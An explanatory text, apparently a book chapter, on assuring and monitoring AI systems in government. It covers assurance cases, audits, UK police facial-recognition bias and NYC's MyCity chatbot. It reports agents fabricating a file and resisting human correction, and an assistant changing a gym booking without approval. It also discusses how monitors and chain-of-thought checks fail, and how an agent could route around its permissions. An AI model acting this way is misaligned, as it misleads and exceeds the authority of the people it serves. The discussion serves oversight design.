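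The evidence for staff review is strongest where the reviewer can check a fact against a separate record without redoing the whole task. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. Examples include confirming that a letter reports a change of address and comparing a claimant's declared income with the employer's figure. Staff in Allegheny could also check the software's output this way, by looking up records it had misread.

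The case for staff review is weaker for predictions about what someone will do, because no document contains the answer. The Dane County judge did better than the risk assessment, but reading the assessment didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Summaries are also difficult to review, because checking them against the original uses up much of the time they save. Reviewers can't be the main protection against discrimination either, because an agency has to look for it in the figures for whole groups.

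Green is right that the agency should have to prove its reviewers can do the job. His proposal covers only high-stakes decisions, which clearly include stopping people's benefits. It wouldn't require a public vote on every drafting tool, which would be excessive. Before launch, the agency could decide what result would be good enough, such as clearing 90% of wrong flags and upholding 95% of correct ones, and then run the test with planted files. If the caseworkers fall short with a full file and 90 minutes to read it, the agency shouldn't present their review as a safeguard.

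## Writing the assurance case and having it independently examined

The benefits agency now has a lawyer's opinion, test results and figures on its caseworkers, each held by a different office. An official still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the system stop people's payments. An assurance case sets out the evidence as one written argument, so that the official can see what the decision depends on and others can look for mistakes.

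### From safety cases to assurance cases

Engineers first wrote such arguments for dangerous installations. After a 1988 fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case explaining why each installation was acceptably safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the assurance case as a more general form of the safety case that can also cover properties such as security.

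An assurance case starts with a top claim that rests on several sub-claims. Each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims or on evidence, such as a measurement or an experiment, and the argument explains why the evidence is good enough. The author also makes assumptions about the system's surroundings, for example that next year's claimants will resemble last year's. Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying these assumptions is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering. A defeater is a reason why the argument could be wrong even though the evidence looks sound.

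Aircraft engineers need an argument because they can't test enough. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. The agency can test its one-in-ten limit on false positives in weeks, but it still needs an argument because no test can establish its legal powers.

Aviation also offers a reason to put an end date on approval. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers seek enough confidence for a system's first year, then use that year's experience to justify the next. If engineers have good reasons to think a design has no dangerous faults, a period without failures can justify predicting another about ten times as long. Without such reasons, there is only about an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the longer prediction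 may not be justified for machine learning, because nobody understands its workings well enough. The agency should therefore choose an early end date.

They also recommend relying on the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler software. For example, an ordinary program could restart every paused payment after ten working days unless a caseworker had recorded a reason not to. The limit on waiting times would then depend on a few lines of code that anyone could check.

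### A short case for the benefits agency

The agency's top claim could be: "Until 30 June 2027, the agency may use the tested version of the system to choose which claims caseworkers open, and may pause payment on those claims for up to ten working days." This wouldn't permit a new version, a longer pause or a fraud investigation based on the flag alone.

The table gives the five sub-claims. It uses the earlier acceptance test, on the assumption that the agency has since hired enough caseworkers and tested them with planted files.

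| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness: the law allows the agency to pause a payment because of a flag | An outside lawyer's written opinion | No pause lasts more than ten working days | A court rules that a score is not a sufficient reason |
| Error: the system flags fewer than 10% of correct claims and at least 75% of bad ones | Acceptance test: 5% and 80% | Next year's claims resemble the test claims | The test included too few bad claims to be sure of 75% |
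| Fairness: the false positive rate for disabled claimants is at most one percentage point above the rate for others | Acceptance test: 9% and 4% | The agency's records show who is disabled | The gap exceeds one point |
| Review: caseworkers clear at least 90% of wrong flags and uphold at least 95% of correct ones | Planted files: 92% and 96% | Six caseworkers are available every day | Staff recognised the planted files |
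| Redress: claimants learn about a pause within two days and can get a wrong one lifted | A rehearsal with volunteers | The agency has their current addresses | Claimants don't understand the letter |

An examiner should also ask whether the top claim would follow if all five sub-claims were true. At these rates, caseworkers would clear about 4,508 of the 4,900 wrong flags a year, and 392 people would still wrongly lose their benefit. The agency would find 1,536 bad benefit claims, but none of the sub-claims shows that this justifies 392 wrong decisions and 4,900 needless pauses. The agency has to argue this separately, preferably by comparing the system with a simpler rule.

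### When a sub-claim fails

The fairness sub-claim is false, because the gap is five percentage points and the limit is one. The approver should refuse permission, even though the evidence supports the other four sub-claims. They may feel pressure to raise the limit to five points, or to approve the system now and ask for an improvement plan. Either way, disabled claimants would face the same needless pauses. The agency can change a badly chosen limit, but someone outside the project should decide whether to do so, for reasons that would have been just as good before the test.

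The approver can still permit a smaller use, such as a trial until 31 March 2027 in which nobody sees the flags, while the supplier looks for the cause. If the rate of wrong flags for other claimants stayed at 4%, the rate for disabled claimants would have to fall to 5%, which means cutting wrong flags on them from 1,764 a year to 980.

The agency would then test the new version on fresh claims and update the whole case. Removing flags from disabled claimants could make the system miss more bad claims, so the error sub-claim would need new evidence. The approver should keep the refusal on file with the original limit and result, so that a later official can't mistake the second application for the first.

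Letting the system choose files without pausing payments would do less harm, but disabled people with correct claims would still be more than twice as likely as others to face needless questions. The agency would have to decide how large a difference it could defend for that use.

### The risk of confirming a decision already made

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They can always find some evidence for a conclusion they have already reached.

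In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have found the danger. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser for not checking the work properly.

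One reply is to make authors state the defeaters in advance. The agency can't easily overlook its fairness problem when the one-point limit appears beside results of 9% and 4%. But authors can choose defeaters they know won't happen, so a reviewer should write a separate list before reading theirs.

Bloomfield and Rushby also call for "dialectical examination", in which someone argues against the case. The agency could give an outsider two weeks and access to the test data for this. It could also ask a claimants' organisation to attack the redress sub-claim. Any challenge the author couldn't answer would stay in the document for the approver to see.

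Publishing the assurance case lets people the agency didn't choose criticize it. The agency can't publish every detail of how the system picks claims, because some people would use those details to avoid detection. But it can publish the requirement that the false positive rate stay below 10%, which wouldn't help anyone commit fraud. A published version can also look better than the internal one, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed.

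These replies make self-deception harder, but they work poorly if a minister has already promised the savings, so the agency should finish the case before anyone puts the savings into a budget. Even a biased case has some value, because an examiner can see which step is weak without reconstructing the reasoning from several offices' files.

### Choosing an examiner

The table compares five possible examiners. An accredited laboratory is one whose competence a recognised body has checked.

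| Examiner | Independence | Access | Skill | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Low, because they work for the same organisation | Files, staff and the running system | Know the service, but perhaps not machine learning | Usually advisory |
| Paid third-party assurers | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Whatever the contract allows | Often specialised, but uneven | None beyond the contract |
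| Accredited laboratories | The client often pays, but published standards limit how far the client can influence the method | Need the software and suitable test data | Strong on measurement, not on legal authority | Can report a failure but not stop the system |
| Regulators | Usually protected by law | Can often demand documents | Spread across many industries | Can often order changes |
| State audit offices | High, because they report to parliament | Usually have a legal right to papers | Strong on management and spending, but often new to testing AI | Recommend and publish |

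The agency needs more than one of these examiners. A laboratory could check the error and fairness results, an outside lawyer could check the legal authority, and internal auditors could check whether six caseworkers turn up every day. The audit office should be able to see everything, including reports the agency would prefer not to publish.

### Britain's market for third-party assurers

The British government wants more firms to sell independent examinations. In its September 2025 roadmap, it counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Independent third parties make up a fairly small part of the market, which also includes developers and users that check their own systems.

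The roadmap proposed a consortium to work on professional standards, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need. The government launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for information technology, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". This doesn't mean the policy has been cancelled, but it is unclear how much of the plan the present government will carry out.

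The agency also can't tell from a voluntary code whether a particular firm is any good. It could ask each firm for an earlier report in which the firm told a client that a system wasn't ready. If a firm has never written one, its clients' systems may all have been ready, but the agency should ask how the firm chose those clients.

The larger problem is that the examined party usually pays the examiner. An examiner that fails a system may lose the next contract. The party paying can also ask an easy question, such as whether the system is secure, and keep an unwelcome answer private. Having the agency pay instead of the supplier makes little difference, since both may want the system approved.

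The agency could fix the fee in advance, guarantee that the assurer can publish its conclusions, and let its audit committee choose the firm. A better arrangement would be for several agencies to pay into a common fund, which the audit office would use to appoint an examiner for each system. This would take longer and give each agency less say over the cost, so it makes sense only for systems that can seriously affect people.

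### The audit of Australia's tax office

The Australian National Audit Office audited the country's tax office, which it didn't depend on for money or future work. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) was the first in a new series of audits on AI. It covered how the tax office designed, approved and monitored its models, and found the arrangements "partly effective".

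In May 2024 the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built itself. Its own rules required a data ethics assessment for each, but in August it had not completed one for 74% of its models. The auditors also looked at 14 models the office had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and found no evidence that it was regularly monitoring and reporting on their performance. The office also had not clearly defined who should test, review and approve a model.

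One group of models helps assess people's claims for work-related expenses. Tax officials had checked the models for two possible biases, but the auditors found too little evidence that anyone had considered whether the data suited the purpose. Without this evidence, the tax office couldn't complete an assurance case for them, even if they worked well.

The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including defining who is responsible for each model and completing the missing ethics assessments. During the audit, it set up a data governance committee and named its chief data officer as the official accountable for AI, as a new government policy required. It also planned to finish its AI policy by December 2025 and to monitor all its models consistently by December 2026.

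The Australian National Audit Office can't force the tax office to meet those dates, but it can audit the office again. Its *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists a related subject as a possible future audit. The law firm Mallesons, in *AI governance in government*, used the audit report to warn other agencies that they need a central view of their AI and clear responsibility for it.

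The auditors examined how the tax office managed its models, but didn't test whether the models gave the right answers. A taxpayer therefore can't tell from the report whether a model wrongly picked out their return. Caralee McLiesh, the Auditor-General, wrote that her office still had to develop the skills for more technical audits.

### The test of Britain's police facial search

Britain's National Physical Laboratory, by contrast, measured how often a facial search system made mistakes but had no say in how the police used it. Police can use the system to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator and an investigator are supposed to look at every possible match and seek other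 evidence before acting.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The testers took photographs of 401 volunteers, including actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for matches in a collection of about 180,000 photographs. Most of the collection showed people in custody, and it had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and didn't in 3,914.

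When the volunteer was in the collection, the software, made by the firm Cognitec, ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But unless the user sets a threshold for how similar two faces must be, it also returns candidates when the right person isn't there. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found only 91.9% of the people it should have. At 0.8 it found 99.0%, but 2.7% of searches for someone who wasn't in the collection returned at least one false match. The false matches were very unevenly spread:

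| Person in the search picture | False matches at 0.85 | At 0.8 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was nearly 100 times higher for Black women than for white women. That ratio is very uncertain, because only about one of the roughly 800 searches for white women produced a false match. Still, the difference between white people and the other two groups was far too large to plausibly be due to chance. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

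A false match mainly harms the person wrongly matched, whose photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect. That person is usually from the same group as the person in the search picture. The laboratory estimated that if search pictures followed the pattern of police arrests, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7, although they accounted for only about 1% of the arrests.

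The real error rates could be quite different. Most of the test pictures were clear, whereas police often have blurred ones, and the real database is about a hundred times larger. The laboratory also didn't test how many false matches the operators would catch.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

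The forces had a real concern, because a higher threshold also removes correct matches, particularly when the picture is poor. But the figures count possible matches, whether or not they were correct, so nobody can tell from them how many offenders the police would have missed and how many innocent people they would have left alone.

The Home Office published the results in December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. Its summary said the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and that it found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting the police used. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold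 was in use.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard about the bias only a week earlier. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarification. The ICO could make little use of its legal powers while nobody told it about the problem. The benefits agency should therefore promise in its assurance case to report any failed test to its regulators within a fixed time.

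The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, said that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". Wilding and Booth's later report, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for a burglary in a city he had never visited. They held him for almost ten hours after facial recognition software wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage.

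The police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the existing one. The inspectorate was independent of the forces, but according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, it had urged them earlier in 2025 to "fully exploit" facial searches.

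Its inspectors were nevertheless critical. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises their November 2026 findings that some investigators didn't know a match wasn't evidence and some acted without making enough other enquiries. The Home Office had described these human checks as the protection against the software's bias. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO had audited several forces and found that compliance with data protection law "remains inconsistent overall".

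In November 2026 the government also announced a law that will require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that can ask a court to stop a force from using a system (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). But the replacement algorithm will not be available to forces until 2027. At 25,000 searches a month, police will have run more than 600,000 searches between learning of the bias and the end of 2026.

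The Home Office now describes the replacement software as "without bias". In December 2025 it had said, more carefully, that police could use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. The old software had a setting that greatly reduced the bias, but the police stopped using that setting within about a month. An assurance case for the replacement should therefore state the threshold and name who may change it, and any change should suspend permission to use the software until someone has tested the new setting.

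## Monitoring the running system, using its own reports, and stopping it

British police chiefs chose to drop the safer setting on their facial search software within about a month. The benefits agency could lose a safeguard without anyone there deciding to remove it, because claimants' circumstances change and suppliers update their software. The agency therefore has to keep checking the system after approval, and its staff need to know in advance when to switch it off.

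### Setting a baseline at launch

A baseline is a record of how a system normally behaves, which staff can compare with later results. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, divides assurance into four phases and gives the baseline a phase of its own:

- *Pre-deployment*: the project team looks for what could go wrong and decides whether the system is fit to use.
- *Model activation*: as the system goes live, staff record the baseline, set limits for each measure and agree who will respond when a result crosses one.
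- *Operational response*: staff compare live results with the baseline, and retrain, restrict or withdraw the system if necessary.
- *Closed-loop learning*: staff work out why an incident happened and pass the lesson on to the people who design, buy and approve systems, including those in other departments.

Chakraborty compared this model with the EU's AI Act, the British government's AI Playbook, the OECD's AI principles and a risk framework from the US standards agency, NIST. All but the AI Act addressed the baseline only implicitly, and none specified how public bodies should share lessons with one another.

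He is also the founder and chief executive of Responsible Systems Ltd, which builds tools for the second and third phases, so his company could profit from one of the gaps he found. He discloses this, and he cites the passage behind each judgement so that readers can check it. But he coded the documents alone, and nobody has tested whether departments that follow the model notice problems sooner. The benefits agency can still try the model cheaply, because its main counts fit in a spreadsheet.

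A baseline shows how the system normally behaves, which may not be acceptable. If the system treated disabled claimants unfairly on its first day, the agency would record the unfairness as normal and monitoring would not flag it. The agency should therefore compare live results with both the baseline and its acceptance limits.

### A change that the weekly count misses

Suppose the supplier has closed the gap between disabled and other claimants, and the agency has approved the new version. The system still catches 80% of bad claims and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, so it flags 6,500 claims a year, or 125 a week.

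The weekly count will vary by chance. If flags arrive independently, the standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is about the square root of the average, or 11 flags. An alert band extending three standard deviations either side of the average runs from about 91 to 159 flags. Chance alone would take the count outside this band less than once in five years.

Suppose the firm that rents a language model to the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 6%. The average week now has 144 flags, which is well inside the band. About one week in ten would exceed 159 by chance, but a manager who saw normal counts in the weeks before and after might reasonably ignore it.

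Adding weeks together helps because a lasting change builds up faster than random variation. Over eight weeks the agency expects 1,000 flags, and the upper limit is 1,000 plus three times its square root, or about 1,095. At the new rate the total would be about 1,151, with about a 95% chance of exceeding the limit. By then, however, the system would have wrongly flagged about 151 extra people. A four-week total would halve that number but would detect the change only about 60% of the time.

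The caseworkers might notice sooner. Six of them can review 26 files a day, and the system now sends them about 30, so the queue grows by about four a day. Someone should ask them every week whether anything has changed.

A quicker method is to replay old claims. Every night, the agency could run the same 2,000 correct claims through the live system and count the flags. If the count rose from 100 to 120, the system would have to be the cause, because the claims hadn't changed. Simpson and colleagues found that a model's results could change within a month while its name stayed the same, and a replay could reveal such a change on the first night. A language model's answers vary a little between runs, so the agency would first have to measure the usual variation.

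Replaying old claims can't reveal a change in claimants' circumstances, such as a new type of employment contract that the system misreads. The total number of flags can also stay the same while the system gets worse. If it flagged 19 more correct claims a week and missed 19 more incorrect ones, the count would still be 125. To detect these problems, caseworkers have to keep checking a random sample of all claims, including those the system didn't flag, and compare the results for different groups.

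### What the system can report about itself

AI systems can supply some of the evidence, and ordinary software or a second model can add more. Each kind can mislead.

| Source | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The data, version and action behind a flag | They omit whatever nobody chose to record, and accurately record false data |
| Confidence scores | Which outputs the model rates as less certain | A model can give a wrong answer a high score |
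| Declining to answer | Cases the system treats as outside its scope | It may decline easy questions and answer ones it should leave alone |
| Explanations | A possible reason that a caseworker can check against the file | The reason may have had nothing to do with the output |
| Fixed rules that block actions | How often the system attempted a forbidden action | They cover only actions that someone thought to forbid |
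| A second model that checks the first | Outputs on which the models disagree | Both can make the same mistake |

The agency needs to test confidence scores separately. If the system gives 1,000 flags a score of 90%, about 900 of them should be right. Even if the scores pass this test, the agency can't assume that a cut-off will keep working after someone rewrites the prompt, since the share of answers that Yorke's method sent for review varied from 0.9% to 41.0% between set-ups.

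Some monitors also read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a record with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

Fixed rules are the most dependable of these because they don't rely on the model's judgement. An ordinary program could prevent the system from pausing payments to the same person twice in six months. It should also count the attempts it blocks, because a sudden rise is a warning even if nobody has been harmed yet. However, a system that can't pause payments might still be able to change a claimant's bank details, which would also stop the money reaching them.

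A second model is useful only if it catches errors that the first one makes. Suppose the first model misreads 20 letters in every 1,000, and the second, which checks its work, misses 10% of errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, two errors go undetected. But if both models misread the same kind of letter, and that kind accounts for half of the first model's errors, the second model misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, so 11 go undetected.

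Shared mistakes can also grow as models exchange information. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), an Australian government summary of a longer study, describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted. All of them switched to trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

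The Australian summary suggests using different models, since agents built on the same one tend to share blind spots and biases. This should help, but models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. The agency can measure how far their errors overlap by collecting the first model's known errors and seeing how many the second model catches. It should also give the second model the original letter, not just the first model's summary of it.

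### Extra requirements for agents

An agent can do harm between checks. If the agency wants an agent to read claimants' letters and update their records, it could let the agent change addresses but not change bank details or stop payments.

In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency added guidance on AI agents to its technical standard for AI in government. It advises agencies to decide who is accountable and who may make which decisions, and to build approval points into the agent's work. Agencies should also limit the agent's access to tools and data, monitor its behaviour and permissions, and be able to stop it at once and restore the last safe state if something goes wrong.

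The guidance allows an agent to work without waiting for people, as long as they can supervise it and step in when needed. In its announcement, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) says authorised staff should be able to watch the system in real time and pause or stop it. This is sensible, but if the benefits agency's agent updated one record for each new claim, it would make about 400 changes a day, and a person watching them would catch very few errors. Staff should approve the changes that are hard to undo and check a sample of the rest.

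The guidance also calls for auditable "reasoning logs", which the agency should keep alongside a log of the agent's actions that separate software writes.

Agencies need to plan how to reverse an AI system's actions, because the system may be unable to do so itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

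A benefits agency could restore an old address in its database within seconds, but it couldn't take back a letter containing medical details that had already gone to the wrong house. For each action, the agency should therefore check whether it can undo the effect on the person as well as the change to the record. If it can't undo both, the AI agent should prepare the action and leave an employee to carry it out.

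The record of every action should also show which official authorised the agent, under what legal power and with what limits, and which other agents took part. An agent that receives a request from another agent should check the original authority, even when the request comes from inside the agency. Otherwise, the letter-reading agent could get round its limits by sending a request to stop a payment to an agent with wider permissions.

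### Agents from several organisations

Responsibility is harder to divide when agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the Australian summary, sorts these arrangements by how much governance the agents share. The Gradient Institute wrote the study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026.

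In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. If the benefits agency's letter-reading agent passes a wrong address to its record-updating agent, the agency can inspect both and switch them off.

In the next case, several organisations work under agreed rules. Suppose the benefits agency's agent asks the tax office's agent for a claimant's income and receives the figure for the wrong year. The benefits agency can't inspect the tax office's system. It should still answer to the claimant for any pause in payment, and the tax office should answer to the benefits agency for the figure. Their agreement should say who keeps which logs and who may cut the connection. It should also require the agents to exchange data in fixed fields, including the tax year, so that ordinary software can reject a figure for the wrong year. The study also describes circuit breakers, which interrupt interactions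 between the agents when a suspicious pattern appears.

In the third case, no common authority exists. For example, a claimant's AI assistant might report a change of address to the benefits agency, which may not know who controls the assistant. Reid and colleagues say an organisation can either restrict its agent tightly or let it deal only with agents that meet shared standards. The second option requires ways to identify agents and the people behind them, and few exist yet. For now, the agency should treat the assistant's message like an unverified web form and confirm the change with the claimant. Refusing all such messages would be simpler, but it could shut out people who rely on software to fill in forms.

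The study maps risks and controls and makes no policy recommendations. It also leaves out cases in which the people in charge break the agreed rules, and a public body has to consider those cases.

### Whether an AI system can be accountable

Albania has gone furthest in treating an AI system as an office-holder. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a virtual assistant, would be minister for public procurement, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Diella would assess bids for government contracts, which Rama said would make tenders completely free of corruption. Firstpost reports that ministries were to hand over contract decisions step by step. The government had not fully disclosed how people would oversee Diella, and lawyers questioned its constitutional status.

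The idea has some merit. Nobody can bribe software with a gift such as a holiday home, and a system can in some respects be easier to examine than a politician. It can answer questions at any hour, and an auditor could give it the same bid under another company's name to see whether the score changed. That test would be impossible with a human minister, who would remember the first bid.

But repeating a bid is an experiment on the system, and other people have to interpret the evidence and act on it. Accountability also requires someone to bear the consequences. Switching Diella off would not compensate a firm that had unfairly lost a contract, and the government could relaunch the same model under another name the next day.

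Courts hold companies liable even though companies aren't people either. When a company pays damages, its owners lose money, and a court can ban its directors from running another company. A law could give an AI system its own compensation fund, which claimants might welcome. But a fund for Diella would be insurance bought by the government, so it could help pay for mistakes without giving the people who chose the system any reason to prevent them.

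People also decide what Diella assesses. An official who wanted to favour one company could write a contract specification that only that company met, and it would win even if Diella scored every bid correctly. Calling the system a minister makes it easier to overlook that official.

So far, Albanians with complaints have directed them at people and institutions. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government, which she says used her face and voice for Diella without her consent. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* describes a criminal investigation into contracts at the state agency that developed Diella. The contracts allegedly affected did not include Diella's development, so the investigation is not evidence that the system is corrupt. It does show that procurement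 can go wrong in places that a system for scoring bids would not cover.

Albania could keep the benefits of Diella without giving it the title of minister. The country's electronic procurement system from the mid-2000s had no such title, and it won praise for making contracts more transparent, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Diella should supply evidence to a named official, who signs each award and can be questioned about it.

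### Reporting incidents

An incident report should record when staff noticed the problem, which version was running, whom it affected, what the agency did and whom it told. The agency should also record near misses, such as a blocked attempt to change someone's bank details. The report on the silent update would show that the agency took eight weeks to notice it, which is a good reason to start replaying old claims.

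Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a public body to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and to suspend it if it is risky. When the body suspends a system, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discriminatory flags could count.

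An agency can suspend a system only for risks it notices. If the provider's instructions don't mention disabled claimants and the agency never compares their results with those of other claimants, its managers may have no reason to suspect a problem. The agency should therefore write its own list of results that would justify stopping the system.

The Act also doesn't require the agency to tell other public bodies that use the same system, so they depend on the provider or the authority to pass on the warning. Chakraborty suggests that a central government unit publish anonymised lessons from each incident. This could work well for sharing causes and remedies, but an urgent warning has to name the product and version.

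### Deciding when to stop

The benefits agency could agree on these rules before launch:

| Event | Immediate response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags cross the weekly or eight-week limit | New flags stop pausing payments while staff look for the cause | Head of claims |
| The version in use isn't the one the agency tested | Switch off until the agency has tested the new version | IT director |
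| A sample shows that the system flags 10% or more of correct claims, or that the gap between groups exceeds one percentage point | Switch off and restart paused payments | Official accountable for the system |
| The system mixes up two people's records | Switch off and check recent flags | Any duty manager |
| Too few caseworkers are available to meet the ten-day limit | Pause only as many payments as staff can review | Head of claims |

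These rules would have stopped the system after the silent update, even though a false positive rate of 6% is below the 10% limit. The approval covered only the tested version, and nobody had shown that the updated version still treated disabled claimants fairly or caught enough bad claims.

Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. A duty manager who sees two people's records mixed up should be able to stop it without a committee's approval. Only the official accountable for the system should be able to approve a restart, in writing, after someone outside the project has seen the evidence. Regulators and courts may also be able to order a stop, and US federal agencies must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet M-25-21's minimum practices.

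A manager might stop the system too readily. In a normal week, caseworkers uphold about 30 correct flags. If they opened 125 claims at random instead, they would find two or three bad ones, so a needless stop would leave nearly 30 bad claims undiscovered that week. The agency could still find many of those later, but a claimant who misses the rent because of a wrong flag can't go back and pay it on time, so the agency should accept some needless stops.

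The agency also has to decide what replaces the system. A system that flags files is easy to replace, because payments continue and caseworkers can choose files at random or by a simple rule. An agent that has taken over the post room is harder to replace, particularly if the people who used to open the letters have left. The agency should keep enough trained staff for urgent cases and rehearse the change at least once a year. Stopping the system doesn't correct the decisions it has already influenced, so the agency has to correct those separately.

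### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City kept a chatbot running for more than 22 months after journalists showed that it was advising people to break the law. The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring its services together on one website. It announced the chatbot as a guide for small businesses (City of New York, 2023).

On 29 March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published their first tests of the chatbot. It had said that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. Days later Mayor Eric Adams said the city would fix the problems and leave the chatbot online, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). One of his advisers compared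 the chatbot to early online maps.

The city added a more prominent warning not to use the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Fortune (2024) that a city that replaces a person with a chatbot loses accountability and gets nothing in return.

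By September 2024, officials had moved the chatbot from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and added controls on its responses, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). But when a council member asked at a hearing the next month whether business owners would get accurate answers, a city official replied that the owners themselves had to judge how effective the tool was (citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024)). An owner who needed to ask about the law on tips would not have known enough to judge the chatbot's answer.

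In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general government services. It was still officially a test version, and officials later said they had no plans to change that. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published that December, examined how well the city had been monitoring the chatbot.

The city's technology office told the auditors that more than 95% of the answers were accurate. It had divided by the number of question-and-answer pairs it had recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. With all the questions included, the rate for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office's figure also left out responses it had marked "Room for Improvement".

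The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025 people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfied, while the technology office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure doesn't measure the error rate either, because annoyed users may be more likely to rate an answer. The city would have learned much more from a random sample of answers checked by someone who knew the rules.

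The auditors also asked the same question about business waste twice, and the chatbot first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. It responded differently to "NYC" and "nyc", and failed to answer a question about summer camps until the auditors corrected the word order. They pointed out that this could particularly affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. The city's monitoring report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers. The city would have found the problem by repeating a few questions each week.

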